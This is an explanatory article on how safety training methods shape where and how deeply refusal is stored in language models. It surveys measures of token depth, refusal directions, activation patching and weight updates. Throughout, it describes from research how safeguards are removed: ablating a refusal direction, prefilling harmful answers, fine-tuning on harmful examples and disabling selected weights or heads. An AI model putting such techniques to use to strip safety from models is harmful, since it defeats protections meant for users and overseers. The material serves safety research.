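# How the choice of safety training method changes where and how deeply safety is stored in a language model

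## How language models are trained to be safe, and what "deep" and "localized" mean

A language model is a program that predicts text. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to decline requests whose answers could cause serious harm, which is called safety training or safety alignment. Testers usually evaluate this training by sending the model a list of harmful requests and counting how often it helps. This count doesn't measure how the model produces its refusals. Two models may refuse the same requests while one relies on a few internal parts and the other on many, and nobody may notice the difference until someone edits or retrains them. Researchers describe this difference in terms of depth and localization. Depth is roughly how far into the model or its answers the training reaches, and localization is the degree to which a behavior depends on a small,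 identifiable set of parts.

### Inside a language model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 steps. Most assistants use a design called the decoder-only transformer, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture of GPT, Gemini and Claude.

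Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and it keeps a vector (an ordered list) of 4,096 numbers at every token position (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The vector starts as the token's embedding, a stored entry for that token. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because later layers can read what earlier layers wrote, and information stays there unless some layer removes it.

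A layer has two parts. Attention heads, of which Llama 3 8B has 32 per layer, carry information from earlier token positions to the current one. A feed-forward block, also called an MLP, then works on each position separately, through units known as neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the arithmetic of layer $l$ at position $i$ as

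$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}),$$

where $x_i^{l-1}$ is the vector that arrives from the layer below and $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stands for the vectors at all positions up to $i$. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for each vocabulary token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

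A model's weights are the entries of the matrices it uses to process text. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every request. Activations are the vectors the model computes for a particular text. Safety training changes the weights, and its effect on a given request can be seen in the activations.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has only learned to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both occur on web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. First, hired labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, labelers ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and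 a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the assistant answered 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant toward higher scores. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The procedure also lowered scores on some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

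RLHF needs a second model and a steady supply of fresh answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same goal without either. In RLHF the assistant maximizes its reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the model that strikes this balance best has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x).$$

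It takes the starting model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward, with $Z(x)$ making the probabilities sum to one. Rearranged, the equation gives the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y) = \beta\,g(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $g(x,y)$ is the change in the answer's log-probability, $\log \pi_r(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. RLHF commonly assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards (the Bradley-Terry model). The awkward $Z(x)$ term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which training makes as small as possible:

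$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\,\log \sigma\!\Big(\beta\,\big[\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\,\big]\Big)$$

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the answer that labelers preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. In safety training, $y_w$ would typically be a refusal and $y_l$ a harmful answer.
- $D$ is the collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
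- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began.
- $g_\theta(x,y)$ is $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is positive if training has made answer $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
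- $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both values of $g_\theta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training then doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the loss falls to about 0.626. Each training step raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with the largest steps on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

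The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to whole answers, so any internal arrangement that gives the same probabilities gets the same loss, whether it involves many weights or few. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a model can make a long harmful answer very unlikely just by making its first token unlikely.

"Standard safety tuning" below means SFT on examples of refusals, usually followed by RLHF or DPO. Newer pipelines add more stages. The fully open models documented in *Olmo 3* (2025) go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule checks the answer in place of a reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Safety is a small part of the data. In the Olmo 3 mixture, as reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the safety dataset CoCoNot contributes 10,957 of the 2.1 million SFT examples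 and 2,203 of the 150,000 DPO pairs. The order of the stages also varies. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, according to the model list in *Represented but misread* (2026).

Olmo 3's developers released a copy of the model after each training stage, so outsiders can see when its refusals appeared. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each copy of the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful help. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% for the conversational version after SFT. DPO then raised the rate, which was 3.9% after the last stage. On a second test, AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% after the last stage. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case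 study of Hausa, DPO reduced one model's over-refusal, the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused, from 40.5% after SFT to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful request. The name of a stage is therefore not enough to predict its effect on safety. Which answers the training data reward probably matters more.

### Four meanings of depth and localization

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to break into a house. Software wraps the request in a chat template, a set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model's layers process every token, and the vector at the last marker determines the first word of the answer. A well-trained model gives a high probability to "I" and then to "cannot", which begins a refusal. People may mean any of four things when they call this refusal deep or shallow, localized or spread out.

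One meaning of "deep" is how far into an answer safety training still changes the choice of words, usually called token depth. Suppose a reply has already begun with the opening words of a burglary guide. A model whose safety training reaches far into the answer would break off and refuse, while one whose training changed only the opening words would probably continue. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made this meaning prominent in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and called alignment shallow when it mostly affects the first few tokens.

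A second meaning of "localized" concerns the model's activations while it reads the request. A vector of 4,096 numbers can be thought of as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and researchers often find that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made one model decline to list the health benefits of yoga. Safety is localized in this sense if the burglary request triggers a refusal through one direction, and spread out if several directions can each produce the refusal.

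Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds distinct directions for different categories. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for other refusals, such as refusals over a missing ability. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by other researchers, who found families of directions that control refusal and a separate direction for harmfulness. In the burglary example, the harmfulness direction would appear at the end of the user's words and the refusal direction at the template markers that follow. A model might therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

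Localization can also refer to which weights, attention heads or neurons a refusal depends on. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites earlier reports that safety is concentrated in a small part of the model. One traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, where a model the size of Llama 3 8B has 1,024. Another attributed over 90% of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5% of neurons, and a third bypassed a model's safeguards through a single neuron. A refusal that is localized to one direction in the activations could still depend on weights throughout the model, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Dozens of heads and feed-forward blocks could each push the burglary request a little way along that direction.

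The fourth meaning is the stage of training that produced the behavior. The refusal may rest entirely on a short fine-tuning run at the end, or partly on what the model learned during pretraining, the long first phase of text prediction. The finished assistant's answer to the burglary request may not show which. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested this with copies of a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model. One copy was trained on 500 million more tokens of web text, and another on the same amount of text built from harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts. After identical SFT, their refusal rates were about a point apart. An identical round of DPO for general helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. When the 500 million tokens came after four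 trillion others, the advantage shrank to about half a point, so such a small amount of safety text may not have the same effect in full-sized training runs.

### Whether the training method makes the difference

The experiment shows why researchers need to hold behavior equal when they compare methods. If one method yields a model that refuses more, its refusals may also be harder to remove simply because there are more of them. Researchers should therefore compare methods that produce the same refusals on the same requests, and test whether those refusals differ in their token depth, the number of directions they depend on, the share of the weights that stores them, or their origins in the training history. Few studies have managed to make this comparison while holding behavior equal. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same three base models with SFT, with SFT on written-out safety reasoning,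 and with ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. They found that the method changed the internal computation of refusal, but the resulting models also behaved differently. On one set of adversarial requests, the Llama versions gave harmful answers 34.3%, 6.7% and 1.2% of the time.

Where and how deeply safety is stored may matter little to someone who only chats with an assistant over the internet, since the company can add filters around the model and keep the weights private. But anyone who has the weights can alter them, and then refusals depend only on the model's own training. Developers who fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose can also make it less safe, though to a lesser degree. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, its rate of harmful answers on test requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same data raised the rate for Google's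 Gemma 1.1 7B only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on a hundred deliberately harmful examples raised both models' rates above 80%.

Six approaches to safety training compete on this ground:

- Standard preference tuning teaches the model to favor refusals over harmful answers, through SFT followed by RLHF or DPO.
- Recovery training adds texts in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns back to a refusal.
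- Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from those it originally had.
- Adversarial training on internal activations disturbs the model's vectors during training in ways that would bring out harmful answers, and teaches it to refuse all the same.
- Reasoning-based training has the model work out in writing whether a request is harmful before it answers.
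- Safety data in pretraining puts text about harmful requests, or about how AI systems should behave, into the material from which the base model first learns.

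## How the depth and spread of safety are measured

For most measures of the depth and localization of safety, researchers interfere with the model or its answer, then count how many refusals remain. The other measures describe the model's probabilities or activations without changing the model. These descriptions take little compute, but a pattern in the activations may have no effect on what the model does.

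### Token depth

One way to measure token depth is to compare the tuned model with its base model, token by token. Researchers take a harmful request $x$ and a ready-made harmful answer $y$. They give both models the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and compare the probabilities that the two assign to every possible token $v$ at position $k$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence condenses the comparison into one number:

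$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The KL divergence between the tuned and base models' next-token predictions is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose an answer can continue in only two ways, by refusing or by helping. If the tuned model gives refusing a probability of 98% at the first token and the base model gives it 20%, the divergence is 1.48. If the probabilities fifty tokens later are 2% and 1%, the divergence is 0.004. Averaging the divergence at each token position over many answers gives a curve, and safety is deep in this sense if the curve stays high. Qi and colleagues measured this on 330 harmful requests and found most of the divergence in the first few tokens.

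KL divergence counts every change in wording, whether or not it has to do with safety. A model that has picked up a new tone will also differ from its base model late in an answer. As a control, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) repeats the computation on ordinary requests, where the divergence of its own model stayed low while it remained high on safety data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a measure with a sign:

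$$\delta_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This measure is positive only where the aligned model makes the harmful token $y_t$ less likely. Between tokens 20 and 100, the training method in that paper raised the average from 3.3, where a typical harmful token became about 27 times less likely, to 9.0, where it became about 8,100 times less likely. Even so, a model that is unlikely to produce one harmful wording may still be likely to produce another.

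The divergence can also shift to later tokens without extending through the whole response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then commit to a decision before answering. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then vanishes. High divergence at a late token may therefore mean only that the model decides later.

A more direct test begins the model's reply with the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, lets the model continue, and has a judge (usually another language model) decide whether the result is harmful. Repeating this for different values of $k$ shows how the rate of harmful answers changes with the length of the opening. Qi and colleagues saw the rate climb from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew. Unlike the KL curve, this test shows whether the model returns to a safe answer after a harmful opening.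 But a long opening may already contain the harmful content, so the judge may rate the answer harmful whatever the model adds.

The test also misses cases where a model continues a harmful answer even though its activations register the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and examined the activations at those tokens. It reports that harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart from these activations as the answer grew longer.

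Some researchers have tried to derive token depth from theory. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes measuring the size of the gradient, which guides how training adjusts the model, at each token position. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the gradients from SFT and DPO stay small at late positions. Both papers analyze gradients during training, so the finished model still has to be tested.

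Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, define safety depth as a position in the answer at which the model refuses. They treat writing as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with given probabilities, and ask how much training it takes to keep a model in a refusal state. In one example, the probability of staying starts at 70%, each training step raises it by less than the one before, and by their theorem it takes 65 steps to come within one percentage point of certainty. But the probability in this example passes 100% at the sixth step, so they have to rescale their numbers to keep them valid. They also assume that a model never stops refusing once it starts, while a real model can apologize and then help anyway. The theory gives conditions on training but no way to measure an existing model.

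### Refusal directions

As a formula, the refusal direction is the average activation on a set $H$ of harmful requests minus the average on a set $S$ of harmless ones:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} a_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} a_i^{(l)}(x)$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind and computed a candidate for every layer and every template token after the request. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) spells out their selection procedure. The procedure keeps the candidate whose removal leaves the fewest refusals, among those that cause refusals when added to harmless requests, change the model's probabilities on harmless requests very little when removed (a KL divergence below 0.1), and come from the first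 80% of the layers.

Directional ablation then removes the component along that direction from every activation $a$:

$$a' = a - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} a)$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. If an activation is $(3, 4)$ and the direction is $(1, 0)$, what remains is $(0, 4)$. The result of the test is the fall in the refusal rate.

A large fall shows that at least one influential direction exists. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name. The method used to select a direction can also favor those that affect the first word of the answer. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) scores directions by the probability of words such as "Sorry" at the first output token, so it could pass over a direction that controls refusals later in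 the answer.

Test results also depend on the setting. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B's weights, the model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its standard system prompt (the developer's opening instructions) and 79.9% without it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) removed increasing amounts of a refusal direction. In every model where refusals broke down in both conversation and tool use, the tool-use refusals broke down after a smaller amount was removed.

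A direction in a model's activations can predict refusal without causing it. To show that it causes refusal, researchers need to change the activations along that direction and check whether refusal changes. A direction computed as the difference between the average activations for two sets of text reflects everything that distinguishes the sets, including topic, length and tone. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) found that a score based on the average representation of safe answers ranked answers less well than simple features of their style did.

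In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) ablated the refusal direction at each training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The copy released after SFT and the later copies all refused nearly every one of 60 harmful requests, and their refusal directions were nearly parallel, but ablation removed far fewer refusals from the SFT copy than from the later ones. A monitor that reads the direction might therefore work equally well on all the copies, even though the SFT copy depends on it less.

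### Variance explained and stable rank

Averaging hides how much the individual requests differ. To measure that, researchers put the activations into a matrix. In Labunets's version each row is the activation for one harmful request minus the average harmless activation. Singular value decomposition finds the perpendicular directions along which the rows extend furthest and gives each a singular value, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, for how far they extend. The share of the total that the first $k$ directions account for, which researchers often report as variance explained, and the stable rank are

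$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}, \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

A matrix with singular values of 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of $(100+1+1)/100 = 1.02$, and its first direction accounts for 98% of the sum of the squared singular values. A matrix with singular values of 5, 5 and 5 has a stable rank of $(25+25+25)/25 = 3$, and its first direction accounts for a third of the sum. Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 3. Labunets measured stable ranks of about 1 to 3 for the refusal activations of OLMo 2 1B.

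The result depends on whether researchers subtract the average row first. Suppose two harmful requests have the rows $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. The stable rank is 1.01, and the leading direction is the horizontal shift that the requests share. Principal component analysis, the usual way to compute variance explained, starts by subtracting the average row, here $(10, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. It would then be correct to report that one component explains 100% of the variance, but this would give no information about refusal because that component is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

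Stable rank also doesn't measure how strongly a direction controls behavior. Labunets warns that a layer can have a high stable rank but little influence on refusal, and therefore compares values only at fixed or matched layers. Similar measures for weights have the same limitation. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) computed how concentrated the safety-related weight changes were in several models. The ratio of the first singular value to the second was 69 and 90 in two models that were broken by adaptive attacks (ones that adjust to the model), and 77 and 96 in two robust models.

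### Many directions and backup mechanisms

A model with many refusal directions has multiplicity, meaning more than one part that matters, but it may not have redundancy. Two sensors in a burglar alarm are redundant if either one can set it off, because a burglar then has to disable both. If the alarm rings only when both sensors are triggered, the burglar needs to disable only one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions, in which every mixture of the basic directions was meant to control refusal. They drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. Ablating a single direction was often enough to make the models answer harmful requests, though less reliably in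 larger cones, so having several refusal directions provided little redundancy in this test.

Nor does a right angle between two directions make them independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, the second one also weakened in later layers, because those layers compute with everything in the residual stream. They proposed a stricter standard, representational independence: ablating either direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way.)

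They still found several such directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate. With four or more, the rate was higher than when ablating the single difference-in-means direction. Some refusals had evidently survived the loss of one mechanism because others remained, a sign of partial redundancy. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase, so these were probably versions of one mechanism.

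Directions for different kinds of request aren't backups for each other either. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that models decline for other reasons, such as a missing ability. The mechanism behind those refusals may not make a model refuse a burglary request. A test of redundancy has to use the same requests throughout, disable each mechanism separately, and then disable them together.

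### Heads, neurons and weights

Activation patching tests individual parts of the model. Researchers run a harmful and a harmless request, then rerun the harmful one with the activation of one layer, attention head or MLP replaced by its value from the harmless run. Nguyen and colleagues compute the effect as

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

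where $L$ is the score of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token. If $L$ is 4 on the harmful request, −2 on the harmless one and 1 after the swap, $\Delta$ is 0.5, and the part accounts for half the difference. A value of 0 means that the swap had no effect.

A measured effect of zero can also result from redundancy. If two heads can each produce the refusal, replacing either one alone changes little, so both appear unimportant. Similarly, when Nguyen and colleagues steered a single head in a Gemma model, the attack success rate barely changed, which they attribute to the other heads compensating.

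Testing every part is slow, so researchers often first estimate each part's effect from gradients, a shortcut called attribution patching. These estimates can have the wrong sign, and rankings of parts may also be unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their requests, the rank correlation was only 0.39 for one Gemma model, compared with 0.93 for a version trained differently.

Other researchers go down to single weights. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) scores the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, as

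$$I_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ across a set of example answers. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 10 scores 5, and a weight of 2 on an input of size 1 scores 2. The paper ranks the weights once on safety examples and once on ordinary ones, and keeps those that rank high only on safety. Researchers then disable the selected weights and count the refusals that remain. The measure is the share of the model they had to disable.

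That share is the size of one set of weights whose removal breaks refusal. It doesn't show how much of the model takes part in refusing, because removing a small part can disable a mechanism that involves many others. Reports that safety depends on 50 attention heads, on 5% of neurons and on a single neuron therefore need not conflict. The selection also leaves out weights that matter as much for general ability as for safety, so if every safety weight were like this, the list would be empty.

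### Fading under further training

Researchers can also keep training the model on other data and record how quickly refusals disappear. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples, its harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Training steps are hard to compare across studies because the effect of a step depends on how much it adjusts the weights and how many examples it uses. The choice of training data can also change the result. Gemma's safety looked far more durable than Llama's after training on dialogue summaries, but not after training on harmful examples. How quickly a model loses its safety also doesn't show where that safety was stored, because training may have overwritten a few crucial weights or shifted all the weights slightly.

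### Errors in counting refusals

All the intervention tests rely on a person or program to decide what counts as a refusal or a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of measuring over-refusal on harmless requests to one Gemma model. A search for typical refusal phrases gave a rate of 36.0%, while Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, gave 0.0%. The rates differ because the classifier checks only whether content is safe, and a needless refusal is safe. For their base model, the phrase search gave the lower rate, 0.4% compared with 3.2%, probably because base models don't use the standard phrases.

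Incoherent output causes a related error. If an intervention makes a model repeat one word, a search for refusal phrases finds none, so the intervention may appear to have removed safety. A content classifier may label the same text safe. Nguyen and colleagues saw such repetition when they steered a Llama model through one attention head, and concluded that they could not reliably measure its attack success rate. Steering the whole residual stream of that model also reduced its accuracy on a knowledge test from 35.5% to 16.5%, and stronger steering reduced it to zero.

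These failures can occur when steering or ablation pushes activations outside their normal range. Suppose activations along the refusal direction average 20 for harmless requests and 28 for harmful ones. Ablation sets them all to 0, a value the later layers may never have encountered. If the model then stops refusing, general damage could be the reason. Wollschläger and colleagues found that for many models, most difference-in-means directions had side effects too large for a usable test. Checking answers to harmless requests and ablating random directions for comparison helps distinguish the loss of refusal from general damage.

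Small differences in refusal results may reflect variation between runs, even when the output is fluent. In two runs of the same Gemma model under matched conditions, the refusal labels differed for 18 of 256 harmless requests.

### Why there is no single score

Several groups have tried to combine internal measurements into one number. *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (2025) measures how cleanly activations for safe and unsafe text separate into clusters:

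$$\text{AQI} = \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{\text{XBI}} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{CHI}$$

XBI reflects how compact the clusters are, and CHI reflects how far apart they are. The weight $\lambda$ can be set anywhere between 0 and 1, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two models. *N-GLARE* (2025) also scores models from their internal states, and compares the resulting ranking with results from red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful answers. Neither kind of agreement shows that the measured pattern causes the refusals.

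In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take refusal directions from a developer's official model and measure how closely the activations of modified versions follow them on harmful requests. They convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100 using models with known attack success rates. Across 18 modified models, the score had a correlation of 0.934 with measured safety, which makes it useful for screening.

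The score can still be misleading for an individual model. One modified Gemma followed the refusal directions less closely than the official version, but gave harmful answers to only 7.6% of requests, compared with 23.0% for the official version. The formula also gives every official model the same score, about 97.7, regardless of how it behaves. Huang and colleagues warn against reading the score as the probability that a model is safe.

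Different measures can rank the same models differently, and a better formula wouldn't change that. One model might return to refusing after fifty harmful tokens but stop refusing when someone ablates a single direction, while another withstands the ablation but continues a harmful answer after five tokens. A developer worried about manipulated answers would consider the first model's safety deeper, and one worried about edited activations would choose the second. Testing both models with further training could produce a different ranking again, because training can alter many directions at once. Even the two token measures can give conflicting results, since a model may differ from its base model at every position and still complete the harmful answer if most of the difference is in style.

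In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue for reporting capability, behavior under attack and developers' disclosures separately instead of merging them into one safety score. They also want researchers to validate internal indicators before using them as safety metrics. For measurements of depth, this means reporting each result in its own unit, along with the test that produced it and the model's refusal rate and general ability before and after the intervention.

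## Which weights standard safety tuning changes

Developers of open models often publish copies of a model from before and after preference tuning. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives the update, which shows how much training changed each weight. An update is sparse if most of its entries are zero and dense if few are. If preference tuning changes only a few weights, the model's safety might seem to be stored in them.

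### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released copies of ten models trained with seven algorithms. They classify DPO and its relatives as reinforcement learning, alongside algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. By their count, reinforcement learning changed about 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT changed 85% to 94%. DPO changed 18.6% of the weights in Tulu 3 8B, an open model, and 4.8% in the 70B version. Safety was at most part of what these models learned, so the figures describe preference tuning in general.

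The count also depends on what qualifies as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignore movements of up to 0.00001, and this allowance hides much more in some models than in others:

| Model | Training method | Share that moved by more than 0.00001 | Share that moved by more than 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 19% | 24% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 5% | 12% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 4% | 28% |
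| Mistral 7B (Base-SFT) | SimPO | 9% | 37% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 31% | 32% |

Even under the stricter count, most weights did not change. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, with similar shares in every layer, but the layer normalization weights, which rescale vectors between computations, hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes a less even pattern in 7B models, where most changes fell in the middle layers after both reinforcement learning and SFT.

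Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training, freezing every weight that hadn't changed the first time. The DPO model trained this way averaged 41.9% across five tests, compared with 40.3% after full training, and 94.0% of its weights matched those of the fully trained model. Much of that match is automatic, because the frozen weights kept their original values in both runs. The test scores are better evidence that the frozen weights didn't need to change.

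### Sparse and full-rank at once

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that can't be built by adding and scaling the others. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank on average. A sparse update can have full rank, as two small examples show:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

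Update $A$ changes 4 of 16 weights, but no row can be built from the others, so its rank is 4. Update $B$ changes all 16 weights but has a rank of 1, because every row is a copy of the first. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, changing one weight per row, or 0.02% of the total, can give the update full rank.

A full-rank update can still be concentrated in a few directions, since a full-rank matrix can have a stable rank close to 1. Real updates also tend to be concentrated, according to Altaf (2026) in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. In an SFT update to a small Qwen model, 97% of the directions had at least 1% of the strength of the strongest one, close to the 99.6% for random noise. But the update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, because it had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

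Neither measure shows what the model learned. Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then again on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half, which left no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance. Yet their updates had nearly the same stable rank, 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum, and the updates' strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs. The experiment used one small model that had learned its preferences only weakly, so the measures might differ more after stronger training.

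### Why so few weights appear to change

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparsity mainly to training on text that the model would be likely to write itself. SFT on only the good answers from the model itself changed about 9% of the weights, while DPO on text unlike the model's own changed over 92%. The source of the training text therefore seems to matter more than whether the method is SFT or DPO. Removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model made little difference, with GRPO changing 30.2% of the weights with the penalty and 31.2% without it.

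A possible mechanism comes from Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*. They prove a limit on the average gradient $g_i$ for each weight $\theta_i$:

$$|g_i| \le c\,\sqrt{F_i}, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ is an answer the model generates, and $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of such answers respond to a small change in the weight. The factor $c$ depends on the training method. In SFT, $c$ grows with the mismatch between the training answers and the model's own, so the limit is looser when the training answers come from another source.

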